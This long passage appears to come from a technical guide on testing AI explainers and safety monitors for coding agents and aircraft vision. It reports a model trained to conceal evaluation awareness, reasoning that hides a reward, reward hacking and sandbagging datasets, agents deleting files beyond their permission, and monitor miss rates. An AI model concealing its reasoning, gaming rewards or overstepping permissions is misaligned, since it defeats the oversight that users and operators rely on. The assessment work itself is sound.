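Evidence from a model with a deliberately trained behaviour is discouraging for other tools with the same purpose. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. The sign shows whether the model recognised an evaluation in each response, which is normally unknown. With an instruction that identified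 it as this kind of model, it used the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on 14.8% of a sample of real user conversations.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They tested ten probes, 22 measures based on words the activations made likely, and activation oracles. None did consistently better than chance. The team built these tools on the original model and then applied them to the retrained one, which may explain part of the failure. They did not test natural language autoencoders. But this should have been an easy case, because the planted model relied on conspicuous cues.

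### Whether explanations help anyone predict the model

Karvonen and colleagues used their prompt experiments to test whether an agent could predict, from a transcript of a model's behavior, if a proposed change to the prompt would change that behavior. Some agents could also consult a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a list of active features. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the frequency of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15 points.

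None of the three tools improved the predictions. This held for both models under study and for predicting agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behavior, the natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The agents could already read the transcript, so a list of related ideas added little.

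This seems to conflict with an earlier success. Anthropic had secretly trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and asked auditing agents to find the motive behind its odd habits. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12–15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted motive is easier to find because it shows up as an idea that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behavior is often in the prompt, but it is hard to tell which of the prompt's many features mattered.

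The predictions were about two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, so explainers of more capable models may do better. Still, a supplier who claims that an explainer reveals why its system acts as it does should be able to show at least this much improvement over reading the transcript.

### A model's written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. This text may leave out what influenced the answer, even though it comes from the model itself. In a small experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a hidden instruction indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the result depended heavily on the exact prompt.

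Omissions can also become more common from one version to the next. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's tests of two successive Claude models. When the models were asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5%. Spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Some of the gap between the prompted and spontaneous rates may come from the question, which can prompt the model to notice clues it had missed. But an assessor who read only the written reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests, when it was probably more aware.

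Training can make such self-reports more accurate, although the gains may be narrow. The usual method is to plant a hint in a question and reward the model for acknowledging the hint when it affected the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite one method that gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. Written reasoning is weak evidence that a system had no other reason for acting, but it may still be valuable to a monitor, which can act on an incriminating statement even if the reasoning is incomplete.

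### Proposed repairs

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training score. A reconstructor that must produce a single best guess gains nothing from some true information. If an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, the statement "it is horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the best single guess is still zero. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred version of the activation and rewards explanations that help recover the original. If the blurred version could have come from either "up" or "right", the statement "it is horizontal" shows that the original was "right".

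The change reduced false claims without much loss of useful information. The table shows the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Model explained | Anthropic's released explainer | Retrained by the original method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none tested | 81.3 | 72.8 |

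Most claims still fail the check, so Flow-NLA is a better starting point for research but not yet a source of evidence for a safety case.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, separate two jobs that activation oracles combine. One model tries to recover the original text from the activation, and another answers questions using only the recovered text. An assessor can read the recovered text to see where an error arose. The method beat the best earlier one by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about general meaning and 9.3 points on details, but its best scores were around 64%, and many of its recovered texts were highly repetitive. It also addresses what the model being explained has read, which is easier to determine than why that model acted.

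Dingeto's remedy changes the model being explained. During training, small added components check that chosen facts remain easy to read from the activations. In the made-up stories, explanations of these facts became almost entirely true and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, explainers named words that were in the text about 45% of the time, up from 6%. A separate probe was much more reliable: given one true and one false claim, it scored the true one higher 96% of the time.

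The method helped only with the 64 words chosen in advance. A supplier could use it for a short list of safety-relevant facts, but would have to apply it before testing the system, because it changes the system. It is also untested on large models.

### A test procedure

An assessor can combine these experiments into a procedure for cases such as a supplier offering heat maps as evidence that its X-ray model does not rely on stray marks at the edge of the film. The same procedure applies to a prose explainer, with activations in place of images.

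1. *State the claim so that it could turn out false.* "The heat maps show that the model looks at the lungs" is too vague. "Erasing the marks changes fewer than 1% of diagnoses" is testable, and the assessor can test it by erasing the marks, without a heat map. The supplier should then cite that experiment. The explainer needs to pass the remaining steps only if the claim goes beyond what such experiments can cover, for instance that the model relies on no irrelevant feature at all.

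2. *Randomise the model and mismatch the explanations.* If the maps look the same after the assessor has scrambled the model's weights, they reveal nothing about the model. For a prose explainer, the assessor can also swap the explanations of two similar inputs. Lek and colleagues use pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and ask who lent the book. An explanation that says only that someone lent a book gives no help. The control cases need care too. Dingeto first compared each activation with its neighbour in the dataset, which often came from the same document, and so got a control score well above chance.

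3. *Intervene on the supposed cause.* Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the answer. When researchers replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The assessor should compare such a change with a random one of the same size, and should also remove the supposed cause to see whether the behavior continues. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found fifteen features in the small model GPT-2 that responded strongly to particular names in a task about who received an object. Removing one weakened the model's preference for the matching name, but with all fifteen removed, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. The features contributed to the answer, but the model did not need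 them. The features that responded most selectively also tended to have less effect on the answer.

4. *Try the explainer on models with a known cause.* The assessor trains one copy of the X-ray model on films where every pneumonia case carries a mark, and another on films where the marks are random. A useful explainer should expose the first copy and clear the second. Reviewers should not know which copy they are examining or that marks are the issue, since it is much easier to find something when told where to look. Because planted causes may be unusually conspicuous, the assessor should add natural cases confirmed by experiment, like the misleading names in Gemma's programming error.

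5. *Score individual claims.* An average score for whole explanations can hide a large number of false details. The assessor should report themes, names and details separately, and check claims about the model's reasoning separately from claims about the input. The checking method itself needs checking. When Dingeto used one language model to change single claims, only 68% of its edits changed just the intended claim. The faulty edits made claims appear about seven times as important to the reconstruction as they were.

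6. *Repeat the test with an independent evaluator.* A reconstructor that did not train with the verbalizer will expose private codes. A second reader should attempt the same predictions from the transcript alone, to show what the explainer adds. The supplier may object that only a copy of the model can explain it well, as the results of Li and colleagues suggest. But Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict both their own behavior and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction, so an outside evaluator is at least worth trying.

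The assessor should set the pass marks before seeing any results, based on the number of test cases and how much of the safety case depends on the explainer. If an explainer exposes the planted cause in all 60 independent trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5% at 95% confidence.

### What a pass allows the supplier to say

Passing a test supports an explainer's claims of the tested kind, about the tested version of the model, on inputs similar to those in the test. It doesn't make each sentence of a later explanation reliable. If an explainer is right about themes 90% of the time and about details 30% of the time, its output can support a statement about themes, but the details are still only leads to check. A result for one model also doesn't carry over to a retrained one without further tests.

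An explanation can also describe something that the model stores but does not use. In Dingeto's repaired model, probes could read the chosen facts from an activation almost perfectly, yet replacing that activation hardly changed the model's behavior. Reading accuracy is therefore evidence only that the model represents something, and an intervention is needed to test whether the model acts on it.

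An explainer's results are hardest to interpret when it finds nothing. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model relies on stray marks, and the explainer flags 80% of models that do and 5% of models that don't. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If it flags only 30% of the models that rely on them, the chance falls only to about 8%, so finding nothing is very weak evidence. The detection rate has to come from trials where the cause of the model's behavior is already known, and those trials must examine as much of each input as the supplier will in practice. Natural language autoencoders, for example, write hundreds of words for each activation, so examining every part of a long transcript is impractical.

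Defenders reply that they never meant the tools to provide proof. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for recurring themes, forming a hypothesis and confirming it by other means. False leads do little harm if they are easy to check, as in any debugging. The auditing experiment supports this view, since even a 12–15% success rate is much better than 3%.

Karvonen and colleagues question how much the tools contribute even here. They re-examined the published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behavior, including the unexpected answers in Russian. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the same cause from a description of the behavior alone. The explainer may still have helped the researchers reach the right idea sooner. So a supplier choosing between an expensive explainer and a list of guesses from an ordinary language model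 should try both on the same faults.

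## Testing a monitor on the failures it is meant to catch

Monitors are easier to test than explainers, because a tester can often establish whether the primary system failed and then check whether the monitor flagged the failure. Finding the right failures to test on is harder. An assessor needs to know how often the monitor misses the failures this primary system produces, at a false alarm rate the operator can tolerate. A supplier can easily quote the monitor's accuracy on a public benchmark, but that measures performance on a fixed collection of cases that others have assembled.

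Overall accuracy is especially misleading when failures are rare. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous, a monitor that approves everything is 99% accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a checker accepts the worker's actual errors.

The tolerable false alarm rate depends on the consequences of a false alarm. When Anthropic's monitor blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to proceed, so a wrong block typically leads to one retry. At the reported rate of 0.4%, an agent that submits 500 commands would have about two wrongly blocked. A false alarm during an aircraft's final approach could be more serious because there may be no time for a retry.

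### Unfamiliar images and actual errors

Monitors for camera-based systems look for different things. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort them into three kinds:

- An *operating-conditions monitor* checks whether the system is somewhere its designers meant it to work, such as within a certain range of distances and angles from a runway. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain.
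- An *unfamiliar-input monitor* flags images unlike the training data, which engineers call out-of-distribution detection.
- A *model-error monitor* looks for signs, in the model's internal values or its output, that this particular model is getting the image wrong.

Much research on monitors has focused on unfamiliar inputs, on the theory that a model works well on images like those it was trained on and badly on others. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how far that theory holds, combining 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two types of neural network. They built the test sets themselves, so they knew which images were unfamiliar and could simulate a perfect detector.

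Some of the sets showed kinds of object that the network had no label for, so the network was bound to be wrong about every unfamiliar image. Even on these sets, which should suit the detector perfectly, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the experiments, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. On blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated images, the perfect detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

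Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, which ranked differently for spotting unfamiliar images than for catching errors. The monitor that caught the most errors was not especially good at spotting unfamiliar images, so a buyer who relied on a published ranking of unfamiliar-image detectors could pick the wrong one. Even a ranking for catching errors applies only to the networks tested.

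### The runway study

Dario and colleagues tried all three kinds of monitor on a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained the model, a small object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the model drew no box around the runway or drew one that did not match the true position closely enough.

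The operating-conditions monitor compared the aircraft's position and tilt with the permitted range for a landing. The unfamiliar-image monitor measured four simple properties of each image, including brightness and colour saturation, and rejected images with extreme values. The model-error monitor compared the detector's internal values with those recorded when the detector had been right.

The study reports three measures, each a share of all test images:

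- *Safety gain* is the share where the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- *Residual hazard* is the share where the model is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
- *Availability cost* is the share where the model is right and the monitor rejects the image.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, here 20.2%. The miss rate is residual hazard divided by the error rate. The false alarm rate is availability cost divided by the share of images the model gets right, here 79.8%.

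| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 77% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 80% | 19% |
| Model errors | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 80% | 8% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 52% | 39% |

These results look even worse when compared with rejecting images at random. The unfamiliar-image monitor rejected 19% of all images and caught 20% of the errors, about as many as random rejection would have caught. The operating-conditions monitor was only slightly better, rejecting 20.5% of images and catching 23% of errors. Its result is easier to excuse, since an operator may want to reject images from outside the permitted range even when the model is right. The model-error monitor caught errors at almost twice the rate of random rejection.

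Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues (2021) got a similar result in an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than a random monitor.

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half the errors on the runway images, but they also rejected 39% of the images the model handled well. Dario and colleagues conclude that this reduces availability too much for safety-critical use.

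A second experiment used test images damaged by fog, noise, blur or excess brightness. In medium fog, the model was still right on 74% of the images, but the unfamiliar-image monitor rejected 79% of those. The monitor measures only the image, so it can't distinguish fog that causes the model to make errors from fog that doesn't. Whether these rejections count against the monitor depends on the requirements. The study's definition of permitted conditions excludes fog, so an operator might want the monitor to reject foggy images even when the model is right.

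Heavy noise reversed the monitors' ranking. The model was wrong on 82% of the images, and the unfamiliar-image monitor rejected all of them. The model-error monitor caught only about 6% of the errors, probably because the noise had also disrupted the internal values it relied on. But the unfamiliar-image monitor caught only 16% of the errors under one type of medium-strength blur, presumably because the blur barely changed the four properties that monitor measured. An assessor therefore can't say which monitor is better without knowing which of these conditions the aircraft will meet.

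*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build a monitor from the primary system's errors. For example, the researchers add different amounts of haze and blur to pictures of road signs and measure a sign classifier's accuracy at each combination. They label a combination "normal driving" if accuracy is above 70%, reduced speed if it is between 40% and 70%, and stop if it is below 40%. A second model, the monitor, then learns to predict the label from a picture. The labels are based on the performance of the classifier being monitored, but each label describes a whole batch of pictures. A picture that the classifier gets wrong still counts as normal if the classifier is right about more than 70% of similarly degraded pictures, so the assessor still has to test the monitor on individual errors.

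Some errors matter much more than others. Ferreira and colleagues contrast a car's vision model that misses a pedestrian with one that mistakes a tree for a street lamp. They describe simulations in which testers run the same drive with and without the monitor, then count the accidents it averted and the times it intervened needlessly. This measures coverage directly, but only for hazards the simulation includes.

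### Where failures for testing a language-model monitor come from

For a camera model, a tester can collect labelled images and see which ones the model gets wrong. An agent's failures are harder to collect, because serious ones are rare and people may disagree about whether an action was a failure.

Real incidents are the most relevant test cases, but they are rare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used language models to monitor its own tests but had no reliable examples for checking those monitors. It built MALT (METR, 2025), a dataset of behavior such as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one can). METR found natural examples through human labelling, keyword searches and investigations of suspicious scores, and added runs confirmed to be harmless to measure false alarms.

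AISI estimated the miss rate of a monitor for cheating from cases that staff identified by hand. Such collections, like Anthropic's 52 incidents, leave out failures that nobody noticed, so the measured miss rate may be too low. AISI sensibly reported the monitor's detections as a lower bound on how much cheating occurred.

Constructed cases are more plentiful than real ones. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) describes inserting failures into real transcripts of programming agents. The company, which develops monitors for AI agents, draws on a library of more than 40 kinds of failure, some from actual incidents and others from theoretical concerns. Its *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) uses inserted failures, including exposed passwords and unwanted deletions, to compare 16 language models as monitors. Testers can study severe failures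 this way without waiting for one to happen, but they decide what the failures look like, and the primary system might fail in less obvious ways.

### When one model labels another model's test

Developers often use another language model to label large collections. This makes the test circular, because they need a good monitor to produce the labels for judging a monitor.

Suppose an agent's transcripts contain 100 failures and the monitor catches 80, so its true miss rate is 20%. If the labelling model finds only the same 80, it labels the other 20 as acceptable, and the measured miss rate is zero. If it finds those 80 and 10 more, the measured rate is 10 in 90, or 11%. The measured rate is right on average only if the labelling model's misses are unrelated to the monitor's. In that case, if the labelling model found 90 failures, the monitor would catch about 72 of them, and the measured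 miss rate would be 20%.

Apollo Research compared instructions for monitors and found that monitors gave less accurate severity scores without the scoring guide that Apollo had used to produce the reference scores. Apollo acknowledged that this was unsurprising and that its test might be circular. A monitor with the guide may agree better with the labeller whether or not the labeller is right.

Asking more models to approve the test is not a reliable safeguard. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) reports that two leading language models certified an early version of its benchmark as sound, but a simple statistical test then found a bias that invalidated three of the study's findings.

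Apollo's agenda proposes giving the labeller information that the monitor will not have. If a developer has inserted a password leak into a transcript, the developer can tell the labeller what to look for, which makes the leak much easier to find. The labeller can also use far more computing time than a deployed monitor, for instance by combining several models or using tools to check particular claims.

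For some failures, the extra information has to come from a second run. A single transcript may not show whether a model is sandbagging, because poor work can also be an honest mistake. Xu found that monitors did no better than chance (50.4%) when they had to predict how a second run would have gone. Applying the same rule to a real second run gave 90.0%.

The best remedy is to use tasks whose outcomes a program can check. For example, if the agent may delete only certain files, a program can compare the deleted files with the permitted ones. This works only for failures that someone can define precisely, but it removes the labelling model's judgement from the test.

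### Three permission checkers under test

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses checkable labels to test the monitors in three programming agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents worked on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task had a list of the items the agent was allowed to change. Each monitor judged its own agent's actions.

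Claude Code's monitor missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%), Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%). The monitors also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions. None blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones, though the samples were small.

But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only that user's files, but the request did not include this limit. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the monitor approved the action.

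When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the monitors missed only 8–26% of the same actions and blocked 2–3% of permitted ones. The original test therefore measured the effect of incomplete instructions more than the monitors' ability to apply a known rule. It is still relevant to real use, because people do give incomplete instructions. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else.

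The added rules also changed the primary systems' behavior. In 384 new runs with the rules, the agents proposed no forbidden actions. A supplier who improved the instructions this way would need new failures to test the monitor on, because the agents no longer produced the old ones.

Yang and colleagues also tried a stronger model as Claude Code's monitor. The new model refused all 197 requests for a closer check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. As a result, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

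The usual monitor was also inconsistent. It judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times, missing 13, 10 and 16 of them. A supplier who ran the test once could report a miss rate as low as 42% or as high as 67%.

### Why a miss rate needs an argument

Claude Code's monitor now has at least five published miss rates:

| Failures in the test | Miss rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 52 dangerous actions from employees' real sessions | 17% | Anthropic |
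| 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle out data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% | Anthropic |
| Attacks inserted into real transcripts by Apollo | 7% | Anthropic |
| 24 actions beyond what a benchmark task allowed | 54% | Yang and colleagues |

Anthropic changed the monitor between some of these tests, so the choice of failures doesn't explain the whole spread. But that choice can make a large difference by itself. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues at AISI, 2026) reports that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.0% depending on how the researchers produced the test cases.

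A supplier therefore has to justify treating the test cases as representative of the failures that will occur in use. One approach is to divide failures into kinds and weight each kind's miss rate by how common it is:

overall miss rate = sum over all kinds of (share of failures of that kind × miss rate for that kind).

At the miss rates in the first two rows of the table, a monitor would miss about 16% of an agent's failures if 90% of them were overreaching and 10% were data leaks, and about 7% if the proportions were reversed. The supplier needs evidence for the share of each kind of failure as well as for the miss rates, and a reason to think that the list of kinds is complete.

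Another approach, though a risky one, is to argue that the test is harder than real use, so the true miss rate should be lower. Anthropic describes Apollo's attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, yet the monitor missed 7% of them and 17% of the real overreaching actions. The two tests used different versions of the monitor, but overreaching actions are also plausibly harder to detect. Judging whether a deletion overreaches requires working out what the user meant, while sending passwords to a stranger is wrong whatever the user said. Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

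### Running the test and reporting it

A sound test of a monitor could go as follows.

1. The assessor writes down what counts as a failure and checks that the monitor has enough information to recognise one. If a rule is missing from the monitor's inputs, better instructions may help more than a better monitor.

2. The supplier fixes the versions of the primary system and monitor, the threshold, and the list of actions that the monitor checks. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without consulting the monitor. A harmful edit there still lowers coverage, even though the monitor never had a chance to miss it.

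3. The assessor runs the primary system on realistic tasks and collects its failures. Real incidents and inserted failures can fill gaps, especially for severe failures that are too rare to wait for. Their results should stay separate, because a pooled average depends on how many cases of each sort the tester happened to include.

4. Someone labels the cases without using the monitor or a close relative of it. A program should decide where it can. People should check a sample of the remaining labels, including cases that both the monitor and the labelling model called acceptable, since shared oversights would be among these.

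5. The supplier tunes the monitor on one set of cases, and the assessor measures it on another that the supplier has never seen. After Anthropic strengthened its monitor against attacks that Apollo had shared, Apollo tested it on a separate set. The monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is much better evidence than a retest on the shared attacks would have been.

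6. The assessor compares the monitor with random rejection of the same share of cases, and repeats the test if the monitor's answers vary.

7. Finally, the assessor lets the monitor act and checks whether the harm is averted. A blocked agent may reach the same result by another route, and a rejected runway image helps only if the aircraft has something else to rely on.

If a monitor catches all 300 independent failures in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Supporting the same bound for one particular kind of failure requires 300 failures of that kind.

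The report should give counts for each source and kind of failure, with confidence intervals, and the false alarm rate on ordinary use at the same threshold. It should state how many failures bypassed the monitor, who or what labelled the cases, and how often a human check overturned a label. Alongside the miss rate, it should explain why the cases are representative and list the conditions that would invalidate that argument, such as a new version of the agent or a move from test projects to live servers.

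## Calculating how often the system and its monitor fail together

A monitor's miss rate describes what happens after the primary system has already failed. How often people come to harm also depends on how often the primary system fails:

harm rate = failure rate of the primary system × (1 − coverage).

If an agent takes a dangerous action in one task out of 1,000 and its monitor averts 83% of those actions, harm occurs about once in 5,900 tasks. This calculation works as long as the 83% was measured on this agent's own dangerous actions. Those are rare, so a supplier may be tempted to test the monitor on other cases and multiply its miss rate there by the agent's failure rate. That assumes the monitor is no more likely to fail on the cases the agent gets wrong than on the rest. Software engineers made the same assumption about backup programs in the 1980s, and it turned out to be false.

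### From error rates to joint failures

Suppose two models check the same 1,000 false claims. The first wrongly accepts 100 of them and the second accepts 50, so their error rates are 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, the second model accepts 5% of the 100 claims that fooled the first, which makes 5 joint failures, or 0.5% of all the claims. At worst, all 50 of the second model's errors fall among the first model's 100, and the joint failure rate is 5%. The joint rate can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because every joint failure needs an error from each model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the same two error rates to show that joint failures can vary tenfold while each model's accuracy stays fixed.

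The error correlation, r, determines where a pair falls in this range. The formula comes from scoring each model 1 on a claim it gets wrong and 0 on a claim it gets right. The average scores are then p₁ and p₂. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both models are wrong, so its average is the joint failure rate, J. If the errors were independent, J would equal p₁p₂. The difference, J − p₁p₂, is the covariance of the two scores.

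Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. The variance of a score is the average of its squares minus the square of its average. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p), and the standard deviation is the square root of that. Therefore

r = (J − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

and rearranging gives

J = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

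In the example, p₁p₂ is 0.005 and the square root is about 0.065. With r = 0.28, which Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of probes on different language models, J is about 2.3%. The two models would both accept about 23 of the 1,000 false claims, nearly five times as many as if their errors were independent. The correlation can be at most about 0.69, where J is 5%. It can't reach 1, because models with different error rates can't be wrong on exactly the same claims.

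If the second model is used to catch the first model's errors, only the 100 claims that the first one got wrong matter. The second model catches 95 of them if the two models' errors are independent, 77 if r is 0.28, and 50 in the worst case. An error rate of 5% on all claims is therefore poor evidence that the second model catches 95% of the first model's errors.

Correlation matters even more when failures are rare. Two components that each fail once in 1,000 cases would fail together once in a million if they were independent. With a correlation of just 0.01, they fail together 11 times in a million. An assessor who finds a correlation "close to zero" on a few hundred cases can't rule out a correlation that small.

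### Why separate development is not enough

Engineers first argued about joint failures over *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system takes a majority vote or uses one version to back up another. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the proposal dates from 1978, and people are experimenting with it again because language models have made programs cheap to write. Early advocates hoped that teams who never communicated would write programs that failed independently.

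Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this does not follow. They imagine all the programs that teams might write for a task and give each case a difficulty, which is the share of those programs that would fail on it. Two teams that work in complete isolation are like two random draws from this collection. On a case with difficulty *d*, both programs fail with probability *d*². The joint failure rate is the average of *d*² over all the cases the system meets, and by the definition of variance

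average of *d*² = (average of *d*)² + variance of *d*.

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate under independence. The variance is zero if every case is equally hard and positive otherwise. So if some cases are harder than others, even perfectly isolated teams produce programs that tend to fail together.

Suppose a camera model has to detect one pedestrian in each of 1,000 images, 900 of them clear and 100 foggy. It misses 1% of the pedestrians in clear images and 40% of those in foggy ones, for a total of 49. A separate team builds a second camera model with the same miss rates. Both models miss about 0.1 of the same pedestrians in the clear images (900 × 0.01 × 0.01) and 16 in the foggy ones (100 × 0.4 × 0.4). If their misses were independent across all the images, they would both miss only 2.4 (1,000 × 0.049²). When the first model misses a pedestrian, there is an 82% chance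 that the image is foggy, which raises the second model's chance of missing from 4.9% to about 33%.

The gap can be much wider. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which every program handles the same 99% of cases correctly and all failures occur in the remaining 1%. The programs then fail together 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

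Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or kinds of testing. A case may then be hard for one method and easy for another. The joint failure rate becomes the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties, and this covariance can be negative. The table below pairs the first camera model with three possible partners, using invented figures.

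| Second model | Misses in clear images | Misses in foggy images | Total misses per 1,000 | Missed by both models | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar camera model | 1% | 40% | 49 | 16.1 | 0.29 |
| Radar model | 5% | 4% | 49 | 2.1 | −0.01 |
| Weaker camera model, built differently | 20% | 50% | 230 | 21.8 | 0.12 |

The radar model misses as many pedestrians as the similar camera model, but fog hardly affects it, so it and the first model miss the same pedestrians slightly less often than they would if their errors were independent. The weaker camera model has a much lower error correlation with the first model than the similar one does, but it still shares more misses with the first model because it fails so often. A supplier who advertises a monitor's low correlation with the primary system should therefore also report how often the monitor misses that system's failures.

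Neither theory gives an assessor a number to put in a safety case. Estimating the difficulty of each case would take many separately built programs, and the results describe averages over all possible pairs, not the assessor's particular pair. Littlewood and colleagues also see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They are similarly cautious about backup systems that use different sensors, because these reduce the risk of simultaneous physical faults but the software that processes their signals may still contain related mistakes.

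### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the same program, which read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests. The sets differed so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

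Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If the versions had failed independently, we would expect about 126 such cases, given their individual failure rates. In two cases, eight versions failed together.

One pair of versions failed together as often as their individual failure rates allowed. A version from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a version from Irvine failed on all 323 and on 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the two would be expected to fail together on less than one of the million cases. The Irvine version was right 99.9% of the time, but it would have been worthless as a backup for the Virginia version.

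Some shared failures came from programmers having the same misunderstanding. Each program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which it could do by measuring the angle at one of them. They do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Other failures coincided because the same unusual input happened to trigger faults in unrelated parts of the programs.

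Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that classroom programmers had used a casual process on a small problem, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to a six-version UCLA study in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

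Knight and Leveson replied that the students had done their own testing before the acceptance tests, and that their versions were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, since different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA study had not reported a test of whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. A NASA-led experiment with 20 versions, developed by a process similar to UCLA's, did run that test and also rejected independence.

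Knight and Leveson's case on independence was much stronger than their critics'. The critics were more convincing when they doubted that short student programs can show how often industrial programs fail together, but Knight and Leveson had limited their own conclusion to the problem they studied.

The experiment also gives some support to redundancy. A single version failed on average in 0.07% of cases, while a majority vote of three versions failed in 0.004%, about 17 times less often. Based on the individual failure rates, three independent versions would have failed in roughly 0.0001% of cases, about 40 times less often than the actual three did. The improvement also holds only on average. Littlewood and colleagues note that some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

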